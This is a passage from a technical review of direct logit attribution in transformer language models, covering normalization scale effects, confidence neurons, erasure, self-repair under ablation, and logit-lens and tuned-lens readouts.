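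Hanna and colleagues knew that leaving out the normalization could mislead them, so they checked the results with a second method. They replaced a neuron's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a prompt whose start year ends in 01, let the model normalize the changed stream, and recorded how much each year's logit changed. For the three most important neurons in MLP 10, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern of raised and lowered logits across years and differed only in magnitude. The same was true for the sum of the top ten neurons and, they report, for whole heads and MLP layers.

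This is compatible with the 49% gap. Hanna and colleagues compared patterns across about a hundred year tokens at the same position, where a missing divisor affects every year equally. They had to expect a difference in magnitude, since one method had no divisor. Baroni and colleagues measured the magnitude itself. The two studies also intervened differently, and replacing a neuron's output with its value on a similar prompt usually changes the stream much less than removing a head does.

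The greater-than study supports the frozen scale more directly, because patching the top ten neurons together gave the same result as patching them one by one and adding up the effects. If these neurons had changed the scale noticeably, the two results would have differed, as they do when both heads are removed in the small example.

### Confidence neurons

For a few neurons, the change of scale is almost the entire effect. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found neurons in the last layer with unusually large output weights but little effect on any particular token. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably has some use. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that these neurons regulate the model's confidence. The paper calls these entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is high when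 the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Others call them confidence neurons.

They identified the neurons from the weights. For each last-layer neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its output vector and every token's unembedding vector, then the variance of these similarities. A neuron with a long output vector and a low variance changes all logits by roughly the same amount, and a uniform shift does not change the softmax output.

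Stolfo and colleagues set each of six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 small to its average activation. They measured the change in the model's loss on 25,600 tokens, once with the final normalization scale recomputed and once with it held fixed. No layers follow these neurons, so any difference between the two results must come from the scale. Stolfo and colleagues call the fixed-scale result the "direct effect", while Baroni and colleagues use that term for the recomputed-scale result. The two results did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons. In some cases, the fixed-scale result was only a small fraction of the recomputed-scale result.

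Entropy neurons can change the logits through the final normalization while contributing almost nothing to them directly, because the unembedding matrix barely responds to some directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps a stream of width 768 to 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues computed its singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to each of 768 perpendicular directions, and found that they drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where even a long vector barely changes the logits directly. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions. This makes the stream longer, which increases the normalization's divisor and brings all the logits closer together.

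Head B in the small example becomes such a component if we change the two unembedding vectors from (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 0). Their difference is still (1, 0), so the numbers in the table stay the same, but head B's DLA score is now zero for each token as well as for the difference. Its only effect is to lower the logit difference from 1.414 to 0.849.

An entropy neuron therefore changes the model's confidence with little effect on the ranking of tokens. In Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues found neurons whose ablation changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top-ranked token. They found broadly similar results in GPT-2 medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. When text repeats an earlier passage, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss when the text departs from that passage.

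DLA on a logit difference would rank these neurons near the bottom in all of these cases. Choosing a better pair of tokens doesn't help, because the neurons' outputs have almost no component along the difference between any two unembedding vectors.

If confidence neurons act through the scale, they should stop working in the normalization-free models, where the scale is fixed. In GPT-2 medium, the three strongest confidence neurons by Baroni and colleagues' measure were the same in the original, the control and the normalization-free model, so fine-tuning had left their characteristic weights largely in place. Setting all three to their average activation lowered the original model's entropy by over 3% and changed its loss by about 0.1%. Doing the same in the normalization-free model had no measurable effect on entropy or loss.

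That model is also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original. Losing the confidence neurons is an obvious possible cause, but it can't be the only difference. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three of these neurons in the fine-tuned control for GPT-2 small, its entropy matched that of the normalization-free model, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

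The direction of the effect varies between models. The LessWrong version of *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the top three neurons in GPT-2 small lower confidence, while those in GPT-2 XL raise it, with a tenth of the strength. The paper's appendix also reports opposite effects in the two models, but with the directions swapped. A neuron's weights show that it can change the scale, but you need an ablation to find out whether it makes the model more or less confident on real text.

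### When the frozen scale is safe

For a component at right angles to the rest of the stream, the change of scale depends only on its length relative to the final stream. If that ratio is $a$, then $s/s' = 1/\sqrt{1 - a^2}$:

| Length relative to the final stream | Increase in all other contributions after removal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 15.5% |
| 80% (head B) | 66.7% |

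Removing a single neuron or a typical head often changes the scale too little to matter, as the random neurons in GPT-2 small suggest. But Stolfo and colleagues replaced those neurons with their averages, and completely removing a component with a large constant output could still change the scale a lot. Small changes also add up. Removing twenty mutually perpendicular outputs, each 10% as long as the stream, would raise the other contributions by 12%.

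Outputs that overlap with the rest of the stream need the more general expression

$$\frac{s'^2}{s^2} = 1 - 2\,\frac{c \cdot x}{x \cdot x} + \frac{c \cdot c}{x \cdot x}$$

The last term can exceed the middle one when other components cancel the output. Removing that output then makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalization scales down everything that remains.

DLA scores can also be compared safely within one position. All components there have the same divisor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of their scores or the ratios between them. The frozen scale is therefore a good choice for finding which components wrote towards a token, but the components may rank differently by removal effect. In the small example, head B has the smallest DLA score and the largest removal effect.

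The divisor changes between positions and prompts. An output of (3, 0) scores 0.424 in a stream with a scale of 7.071, but 0.212 in one with a scale of 14.142. If a head's average score is lower on one set of prompts than on another, the head may be writing less, or other components may be increasing the stream's scale. Reporting the scale next to the scores lets readers tell these explanations apart.

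When there is doubt, one can easily compute the removal effect as well, using the recorded final stream and the component's output, without running the model again. One subtracts the output from the stream, normalizes the result and takes the dot product with the same unembedding direction. For the 158 components of GPT-2 small, this means 158 extra normalizations per prediction. If a component's contribution and removal effect differ widely, the component is acting on the logits through the normalization scale.

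## Later layers: erased outputs, indirect effects and compensation

Subtracting a component's output from the recorded final stream leaves every other component's output unchanged. But later layers read the stream that the component wrote to, so removing the component while the model runs may change their outputs too. DLA leaves out these indirect effects because it measures only the direct path from the component's output to the unembedding.

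### Direct, indirect and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses terms from causal inference for a component's effects on the output. The direct effect is the change in the output from removing the component's term from the final sum while keeping all other terms as recorded. The indirect effect is the change from keeping that term in the sum while every later component recomputes its output as if the term were missing. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which combines the two. With a frozen scale, the logit is a plain sum, so the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect one.

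Take a model with a stream of width two, no normalization and an empty initial stream. The token of interest has the unembedding vector (1, 0). Four components run in this order:

- P writes (3, 0).
- Q writes (0, 2).
- N reads the first coordinate and writes its negative there.
- R reads the second coordinate and writes twice its value to the first.

The final stream is (4, 2), and the token's logit is 4. Each effect in the table is the amount by which the logit would fall:

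| Component | Output | DLA (direct effect) | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Q | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| N | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| R | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |

P has a large DLA score, but removing it doesn't change the logit, because N then has nothing to cancel. Q has a DLA score of zero, but removing it stops R from writing anything, so the logit falls to 0. The DLA scores add up to the logit of 4, while the total effects add up to 5.

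N would cancel whatever was in the first coordinate, for any token, so it's also easy to misread its score as showing that N works against this token in particular. Removing N does raise this token's logit by 3.

Some components can only affect the prediction indirectly. A head's output at an earlier position isn't part of the final residual stream at the last position, so it has no DLA score there, however much the prediction depends on it.

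### Erasure in gelu-4l

N's effect on P is called erasure. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that real models need it, because neurons and heads produce far more numbers than the stream has dimensions. Some components might free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a four-layer model in the style of GPT-2. It has a stream of width 512, and Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. To measure erasure, they used the projection ratio

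$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is a component's output and $a$ is the stream at some later point. If a head wrote (3, 0) and the stream is now (3, 5), the ratio is 1, so the output is fully present. If a later head adds (−2.7, 1), the stream becomes (0.3, 6) and the ratio drops to 0.1.

They tracked this ratio for every component on 300 samples of the training data. The most striking result was for L0H2, a head in the first layer. Its median ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1 (counting from zero), and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2 ran. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 write in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they remove a median of 90.7% of its output, and between 70% and 113% in the middle half of cases.

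A low ratio doesn't prove erasure, since the six heads could be writing a vector that just happens to point opposite to L0H2's output. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input to the six heads' value vectors and left the rest of the model unchanged. The ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on the heads reading what L0H2 wrote.

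To measure the effect on DLA, they scored L0H2 and the six heads on the logit difference between the model's top two tokens, at every position of 30 training samples. For the six heads, they counted only the part of the output that depended on L0H2. The two scores had a correlation of −0.702 and a fitted slope of −0.613, so on average the six heads cancel about 61% of L0H2's score. An ordinary table of DLA scores would show this cancellation less clearly, because the heads' full scores also include everything else they write.

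Finally, they searched for tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each on which the model predicts that token:

| Prompt | Top two tokens | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | " bottom", " top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | " State", " University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that ends in `def` | `__`, `get` | 3.02 |
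| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | " Church", " church" | 0.94 |

DLA attributes part of each logit difference to L0H2. But when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its scores stayed the same. Four other heads with high scores on these prompts lost most of theirs under the same test. L0H2 would raise the logit of " bottom" relative to " top" after any text, so its contribution can't depend on the cupboard.

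The constant score is a separate problem from erasure. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt can still raise a token's logit, just as a bias does, so its contribution belongs in the DLA score. The only limitation is then that the score can't explain why the model chose this token on this prompt. The erasure experiments also show that most of the contribution never reaches the end of the model. Averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers helps with a constant score, because the constant favours the right token on some prompts and the wrong one on others. Janiak and colleagues recommend this, together with activation patching to measure indirect effects. They note that they studied one head in one small model.

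### Erasure in larger models

A related pattern exists in much larger models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of whole layer outputs (attention plus MLP) on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent layers tend to write in opposing directions. The cosine similarity of their outputs averages about −0.2 and goes as low as −0.4. Layers further apart write in perpendicular or similar directions. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have the pattern.

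This is much milder than what happens to L0H2. If two layers' outputs are equally long, a cosine similarity of −0.2 means that the later layer removes 20% of the earlier layer's output along that output's direction. But this is an average, and the effect varies widely between directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer by a linear map and examined the fifty strongest directions in the previous layer's output, which account for at least 15% of its variance. Where adjacent layers opposed each other, the next layer tended either to cancel a direction completely or to strengthen it by about half. The next layer may therefore erase one feature that a layer writes and strengthen another.

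They rescaled the earlier layer's output in the later layer's input to check that the later layer responds to the earlier one. Doubling the output made the opposition stronger. Removing it made the cosine similarity positive, especially in early layers, which means that the later layer wrote some of what was missing. The behaviour is learned. OLMo 7B showed no sign of it after 5% of training, and it began to appear by 21%.

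Patrawala and colleagues didn't measure logits, so we can't use their results to work out how far off any DLA score is. Their results also aren't a larger-scale replication of the gelu-4l finding. L0H2's output survives layer 1 and disappears in layer 2, which a comparison of adjacent whole layers would miss.

In Oskin's baseline, with a model the size of GPT-2 small, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction in the final stream, while one written in the last third of the model keeps up to eight tenths. Oskin installed these vectors, and a trained component's output might keep more or less of its direction. Still, the result is a good reason to trust the DLA scores of early components less than those of late ones.

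### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Erasure happens in ordinary runs, while self-repair appears only when someone ablates a component and the remaining ones partly compensate. Wang and colleagues found an early example in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their study of the indirect-object task. When they knocked out the name mover heads, other heads began copying the correct name to the output. They called these heads backup name movers because the heads don't normally do this on the task's prompts.

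Despite their name, backup heads probably do more than substitute for failed heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that these heads also copy names in ordinary runs on more general text. They start copying on the indirect-object prompts too when given the stream that the name movers read. It seems that both groups respond to the same signal, and that something between them normally removes it.

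McGrath and colleagues found compensation between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their prompts asked for facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. For each layer they computed two quantities for the model's top token:

- the DLA score, with centred logits and a frozen scale
- the change in the centred logit after replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts, averaged over 15 replacements

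They expected ablation to have the larger effect, because it removes the layer's direct contribution and may also break later layers. But for most prompts and layers ablation had the smaller effect, and outside the late layers the two measures were hardly correlated.

To see why, they ran DLA again on the ablated model. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top token, while the other attention layers barely changed. Later MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, although the compensation was only partial on average. They had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so practice at coping with missing parts can't be the cause.

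The MLP layers behave much like N in the small graph, and so does L10H7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) found that when earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text, L10H7 lowers that token's logit. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's impact to this behaviour. Ablating the heads that predict the token also removes L10H7's suppression, so the token's logit falls by less than those heads' DLA scores would suggest. Copy suppression accounts for 39% of the self-repair the paper measured on a narrow task, so most of it must have other causes.

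### How much do later components make up?

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text instead of a single task. Their definition is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \mathrm{DLA}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose a head has a direct logit attribution (DLA) score of 0.5 for the correct token, and we replace its output with its output on unrelated text, which scores about 0. If the logit falls by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

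Rushing and Nanda ablated every head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens of The Pile, and repeated this on other models. For many heads in late layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation, so the rest of the model more than made up for the loss. One head in Pythia-410M, L20H14, has sizeable DLA scores that show no clear relation to the effect of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

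Part of the self-repair comes from the final normalization. DLA uses the original scale, so any rescaling of the other contributions counts as self-repair under this definition. In Pythia models, which have parallel blocks, only the rescaling can compensate for heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda looked at one such head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its score was highest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% with its average output, and on all of them with zero.

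Across models, they attribute around 30% to the normalization, but it isn't entirely clear what the 30% is a share of. Their introduction and discussion describe it as a share of self-repair, but their measurement divides the normalization's part by the head's DLA score. If a head scores 1 and later components and the rescaling together restore 0.6, with 0.3 of that coming from the rescaling, then the rescaling's share is 30% of the score but half of the self-repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, which removes cases where the rescaling made things worse. The figure is best treated as directional rather than precise, as they say themselves.

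Much of the remainder comes from a few neurons that stop erasing a head's output. In Llama 7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of the score of head L30H8 in over 40% of cases. The helpful neurons vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely cancelled out.

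The amount of self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to the name mover L9H9 while fine-tuning a model on the indirect-object task. Self-repair for this head grew roughly linearly for a time and then changed abruptly. The paper presents this as an initial investigation.

### Counterweights in the unablated model

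All these studies measured compensation using the DLA scores of later components, which misses any component that compensates indirectly. They also compared only two states, with and without the ablation, which isn't enough to distinguish a component that switches on after the ablation from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish these. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer and otherwise identical wording. In every model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They then gradually shifted the activations of these core neurons from their actual values to their values on the partner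 statement. They call the position on this scale the dose $\lambda$, which is 1 at the actual value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value.

At each dose, they measured how much other directions in the model contributed to the verdict. The directions were single neurons, single channels of attention heads and similar units. They used each direction's total effect within the altered model instead of DLA. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a direction $r$ approximately follows a straight line:

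$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the direction's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a direction a counterweight. N is a perfect counterweight because it always subtracts exactly what P writes. If $\gamma_r$ is positive, the direction passes on the core's signal, as R does for Q.

Of the 81 directions that the core can influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at three doses and tested it at two intermediate doses, where the median error was 9% of the direction's range. They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

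This supports the view that much self-repair is the release of opposition already present in the ordinary run. A threshold response, with no change until the signal is nearly gone, would not fit a straight line. Five doses can't rule out other smooth curves, as the paper acknowledges. The proportion of counterweights isn't representative, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, and read the answer at a single position in one kind of prompt.

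They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The figures are compatible because swapping one neuron's activation for its value on a nearly identical prompt changes the length of the stream much less than removing a whole head does, and because the two percentages are of different totals.

### Removing the highest-scoring components together

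The studies so far ablated one component or layer at a time, or a small core. Oskin removed the components with the highest DLA scores all at once. If later components didn't respond and the scale stayed fixed, the logit would fall by exactly the sum of the removed scores. In the baseline model it fell by about half of that:

| Components removed | Fall in the target logit, as a fraction of the summed scores |
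|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.47 |

Oskin attributes the difference to self-repair by the remaining components, but rescaling could also explain much of it. The median target logit in this experiment is 12.3. Suppose the four removed components had contributed 3 of that. If the remaining 9.3 grew by 16% because the divisor shrank, the logit would fall by only 1.5, half the predicted amount, even if no later component changed its output. If a head or neuron relied on the removed components to raise the target logit, removing them would make the logit fall further. The table shows the net result of these effects.

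Oskin's caution about raw logits applies here too. On the published GPT-2, the fraction is negative, so the target logit rose after Oskin removed components that had added to it. In the baseline, the raw logit and the gap to the strongest competitor gave opposite directions for the effect in only 3% of cases at the typical number of components removed, so the table is more believable than it would be for GPT-2.

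Even with compensation for half of the loss, the highest-scoring components matter. Removing about 13 of them was typically enough to change the baseline's prediction, and removing 128 changed nearly every prediction. Removing the same number of components at random changed at most 5% of predictions.

### What a mismatch between attribution and ablation shows

Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a component has a high DLA score but ablating it does little. Janiak and colleagues treat this as a failure of DLA, which assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the stream. But the arithmetic is correct even for L0H2, because the final sum includes both its output and the outputs of the six heads that cancel it. L0H2's score alone just doesn't measure its net effect on the answer.

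Others suspect that the ablation itself causes some of the apparent repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that replacing a component's output can put a model in an internal state that no input would produce and that training did not prepare it for. They at first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but became more sceptical when they found that some of it came only from a smaller normalization divisor. They advise avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream vector most, and freezing the normalization or patching single paths where possible.

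Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale shows how far an ablation can be from simply removing a signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, 4 is a dose of 1 and 2 is a dose of −1, so setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3. This gives the model stronger evidence for "false" than the false statement itself does. On the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. With activations of 4 and 3.5, zero would be a dose of −15 on the true statement. The strength of the same ablation therefore varies between pairs, depending on how different the two activations are. This could account for some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed, although they replaced whole heads and didn't use paired prompts.

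Artefacts of this kind affect the size of the compensation, but they can't be the whole explanation. In ordinary runs, Janiak and colleagues observed the loss of L0H2's output, and Patrawala and colleagues observed the opposition between adjacent layers. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues reported hold within the range of activations that the prompts produce. The choice of replacement also matters less in some experiments than in others. When Oskin replaced the same components with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, the share of changed predictions differed by at most seven percentage points.

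The remaining view, implied by McGrath and colleagues' terms, is that the two methods answer different questions, and for most purposes this is the best view. Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is if it has a high direct effect and the model fully compensates for its loss. There is no single true effect. DLA measures which components wrote the answer in a given run, while the total effect measures what would happen without a component, including the contribution of whatever took its place. A low total effect also doesn't show that a component did nothing, because if two heads can each do the job alone, removing either one will change little.

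This matters most for methods that use DLA to choose components. Rushing and Nanda argue that the danger is limited, because a few components are usually far more important than the rest and would stand out even if ablation understated their effect by half. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be missed.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested such a ranking on six models. The models had to answer questions from a relevant sentence in a long text, but could not copy the answer word for word. For each head, Gema and colleagues added up its direct contributions to the answer token from that sentence and subtracted its contributions from the rest of the text, scaled to the same length. They then disabled the top heads by fixing their query vectors at an average value. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50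 reduced answer quality, measured by overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the strongest existing method, which selects heads that attend to the very token the model outputs, reduced it to 0.292. Disabling the top 50 from a control ranking, which used attention weights instead of direct contributions, reduced it to 0.148. Disabling random heads changed it little.

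The heads with high scores were therefore essential as a group. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads individually by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten were the same in Qwen3-8B, and three of ten in Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that the heads matter collectively, and don't claim that the task depends on any single one.

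## Reading intermediate states and weights as vocabulary

DLA multiplies one component's output on one input by the unembedding. The logit lens does the same with the whole residual stream at a given layer. Researchers can also multiply an output direction taken from the weights by the unembedding, without running the model on any input. In each case, every token in the vocabulary gets a score, so a researcher can read the vector as a ranked list of tokens.

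### The logit lens as a partial sum

The stream after layer $k$ contains everything that the embeddings and the first $k$ layers wrote. With RMSNorm and a divisor $s$, the logit lens gives token $t$ the score

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(t) = u_t \cdot \left(\gamma \odot \frac{x^k}{s}\right), \qquad x^k = e + p + \sum_{l=1}^{k}\left(\sum_h a^{l,h} + m^l\right)$$

The divisor can sensibly be either the final frozen scale or the state's own RMS. With the final frozen scale, the score is the sum of the DLA scores of all components up to layer $k$, and each layer increases it by that layer's DLA score. With the state's own RMS, the score is the logit that the model would output if it stopped at layer $k$. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face site, describes the lens the second way, as the prediction that results if every later block adds nothing.

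The two can tell different stories about the same run. In the earlier example with heads A and B, the logit difference is the first coordinate of the normalized stream:

| State after | Stream | Score with the final frozen scale | Score with the state's own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 0) | 0.424 | 1.414 |
| Head A | (6, 0) | 0.849 | 1.414 |
| Head B | (6, 8) | 0.849 | 0.849 |

With the frozen scale, the increases are the heads' DLA scores. With each state's own scale, head A has no effect, because it only lengthens the residual-stream vector, and head B lowers the difference by 0.566. The frozen scale is right for plotting how a logit accumulates, and the state's own scale is right for measuring how confident a shortened model would be.

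The choice of divisor affects the tokens' probabilities but usually not their order, because changing it multiplies all logits by the same positive factor. The order can change only if the output step also adds a bias, which isn't rescaled with the rest of the logit.

Only the order matters in the chicken-crossing example from TransformerLens' documentation. The full list of ranks for " road", counted from zero, is:

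| Layers completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of " road" | 4,442 | 382 | 982 | 1,160 | 408 | 145 | 78 | 387 | 6 |

The code leaves out the output bias, so the ranks would be the same with either scale. They improve overall but not steadily, and the last layer alone moves the token from 387 to 6. The last layer may have written strongly towards " road", but it may instead have lowered the logits of the tokens ahead of it, or made only a small change when hundreds of tokens had nearly equal logits. The last layer's DLA scores for " road" and its competitors would distinguish these cases.

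### Top-token lists from weights

A neuron always writes along the same vector $w_n$, so its DLA score splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_n(t) = \frac{g_n}{s} \; \pi_n(t), \qquad \pi_n(t) = u_t \cdot (\gamma \odot w_n)$$

For LayerNorm models, $w_n$ must be centred first. The weight projection $\pi_n(t)$ is DLA per unit of activation, before division by the scale. Suppose it is 0.5 for "Mary" and −0.2 for "John". With an activation of 4 and a scale of 2, the neuron adds 1 to the logit of "Mary" and subtracts 0.4 from that of "John". The same formula works for a feature of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, with the feature's direction in place of $w_n$.

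Sorting all tokens by this number puts those the neuron or feature most promotes at one end and those it most suppresses at the other. Feature dashboards, such as those on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing language model features, show both ends of the list next to texts that activate the feature.

Some dashboards show contributions on particular inputs instead. An example from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, prints positive and negative logit contributions at every token of its texts. Mostly the same fragments recur, with "Mak", "ensuing" and "Chimera" at one end and "NetMessage", "anchester" and "dstg" at the other. Neither group has an obvious common theme. The sizes are also hard to interpret. At the token " a", the feature's activation is 1.01 and "Mak" gets +1.035, while at " Chronicle" the activation is 1.81 and "Mak" gets −7.736. A positive activation times a fixed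 direction can't change sign between tokens, so the printed values must include something besides the printed activation and the weights.

Signs also complicate token lists read from weights, because a negative activation swaps the promoted and suppressed tokens. In models with gated MLPs, Oskin found that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. A dashboard that shows only the promoted tokens for such a neuron may describe the opposite of what the neuron does on many inputs.

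Even with the right sign, a component's token list is only a rough guide to what it contributes. Oskin estimates that a component's output weights alone narrow the tokens it helps predict to about a seventh of the vocabulary, because when the component is active matters about as much as the direction it writes in. Some tokens also appear near the top of almost any list because their unembedding vectors are long. In the last quarter of the layers, the token the model predicted was among a contributing component's top hundred 5 to 11 times as often as this effect alone would produce, compared with 1.3 to 5.5 times in the middle half.

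The individual vectors also align only weakly with the answer. In the GPT-2-sized baseline model, a typical component that contributed to a prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.07 with the predicted token's output direction. The sum of the contributing components' outputs had a similarity of 0.45. The predicted token may therefore be far down each component's list.

The alternative is to describe a component by the predictions it contributes to most, which requires running the model. Oskin applied this method to 1.5 million predictions and found a coherent set of tokens for 48% of the baseline's components. The sets were usually grammatical classes, such as negated auxiliary verbs or units of measurement, and only about one component in a thousand wrote towards a single token.

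### Token-to-token tables

An attention head's weights can be turned into vocabulary on both sides, as Elhage and colleagues did with their toy models. Let $e_a$ be the embedding of token $a$. Leaving out normalization and position, two products describe the head:

$$\mathrm{OV}(a, b) = u_b \cdot W_O W_V\, e_a, \qquad \mathrm{QK}(a, b) = \frac{(W_Q e_a) \cdot (W_K e_b)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The first is how much the head adds to the logit of $b$ when it puts all its attention on token $a$. The second is the attention score the head gives an earlier token $b$ when the current token is $a$. A head that copies has large values of $\mathrm{OV}(a, a)$.

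For GPT-2 small, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but it is the product of two narrow matrices with 6.4 million entries in total. A tool can store just those matrices and compute any row of the table as needed.

These tables describe a head in the first layer reasonably well, because its input is still close to the embeddings. A head in a later layer reads states that already contain information from other words. Gema and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and writes towards "Yuki", a name that the text connects with the tower. A table built from single-token embeddings cannot contain this link, because it exists only in that text. When Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, they used the residual stream after the first layer instead of the raw embedding, which partly remedies the problem.

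### Why early layers are harder to read

Both the logit lens and the weight lists assume that a vector will reach the unembedding unchanged. Later layers can erase the vector or move its information to a different direction. Suppose the unembedding vector of "Paris" is (0, 1). An early layer writes (2, 0), and a later one reads this and adds (−2, 2), so the stream becomes (0, 2). The logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 0 before the later layer and 2 after it, although the early layer had already written the information.

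If the later layer makes this move on every input, a fixed matrix that swaps the coordinates would correct the early readout, but no fixed matrix will be right in all cases if the layer moves the information only when the prompt asks for a capital city. Gema and colleagues similarly note that a learned linear map can in principle correct for linear distortions between a layer and the output, but not for a head whose output becomes relevant to the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

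Oskin's measurements suggest that the change of direction is large. In the baseline, the current token's embedding disappears from the stream's direction within one layer, and the token the model will predict doesn't show up there until layer 8 of 12. An unembedding readout of the layers in between would show little of either.

The problem also affects rankings of early components. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, Gema and colleagues' direct scores put several first-layer heads among the top ten, but activation patching of single heads did not. The direct scores may include a contribution from these heads that later layers cancel or change. Alternatively, other heads may make up for the loss of any one of them, in which case patching understates their importance. Gema and colleagues do not settle the question.

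### The tuned lens

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduced the best-known remedy, the tuned lens. For each layer $l$, this method applies a trained affine map $T_l(x) = A_l x + b_l$ to the state before unembedding it. Training minimizes the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the resulting prediction and the model's final prediction. The logit lens is the special case in which $A_l$ is the identity and $b_l$ is zero.

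The trained map can also correct the score of a single component. If a head in layer $l$ writes $c$, the corrected score, again without normalization, is

$$\mathrm{DLA}^{\mathrm{TL}}_c(t) = u_t \cdot A_l c$$

so each layer gets its own version of the token's direction. The bias $b_l$ belongs to no component. It drops out of Gema and colleagues' method anyway, because they subtract the contributions of one part of the text from those of another.

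They used this version to check their ranking of heads that retrieve answers from a long text. The plain ranking favours late layers, which could be an artefact of counting only the direct path. On Gemma 3 27B, the corrected scores were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60, although two heads appeared in layer 11 that the plain ranking had missed. Patching single heads in two other models also identified mostly upper layers. The concentration in late layers therefore seems real in these models.

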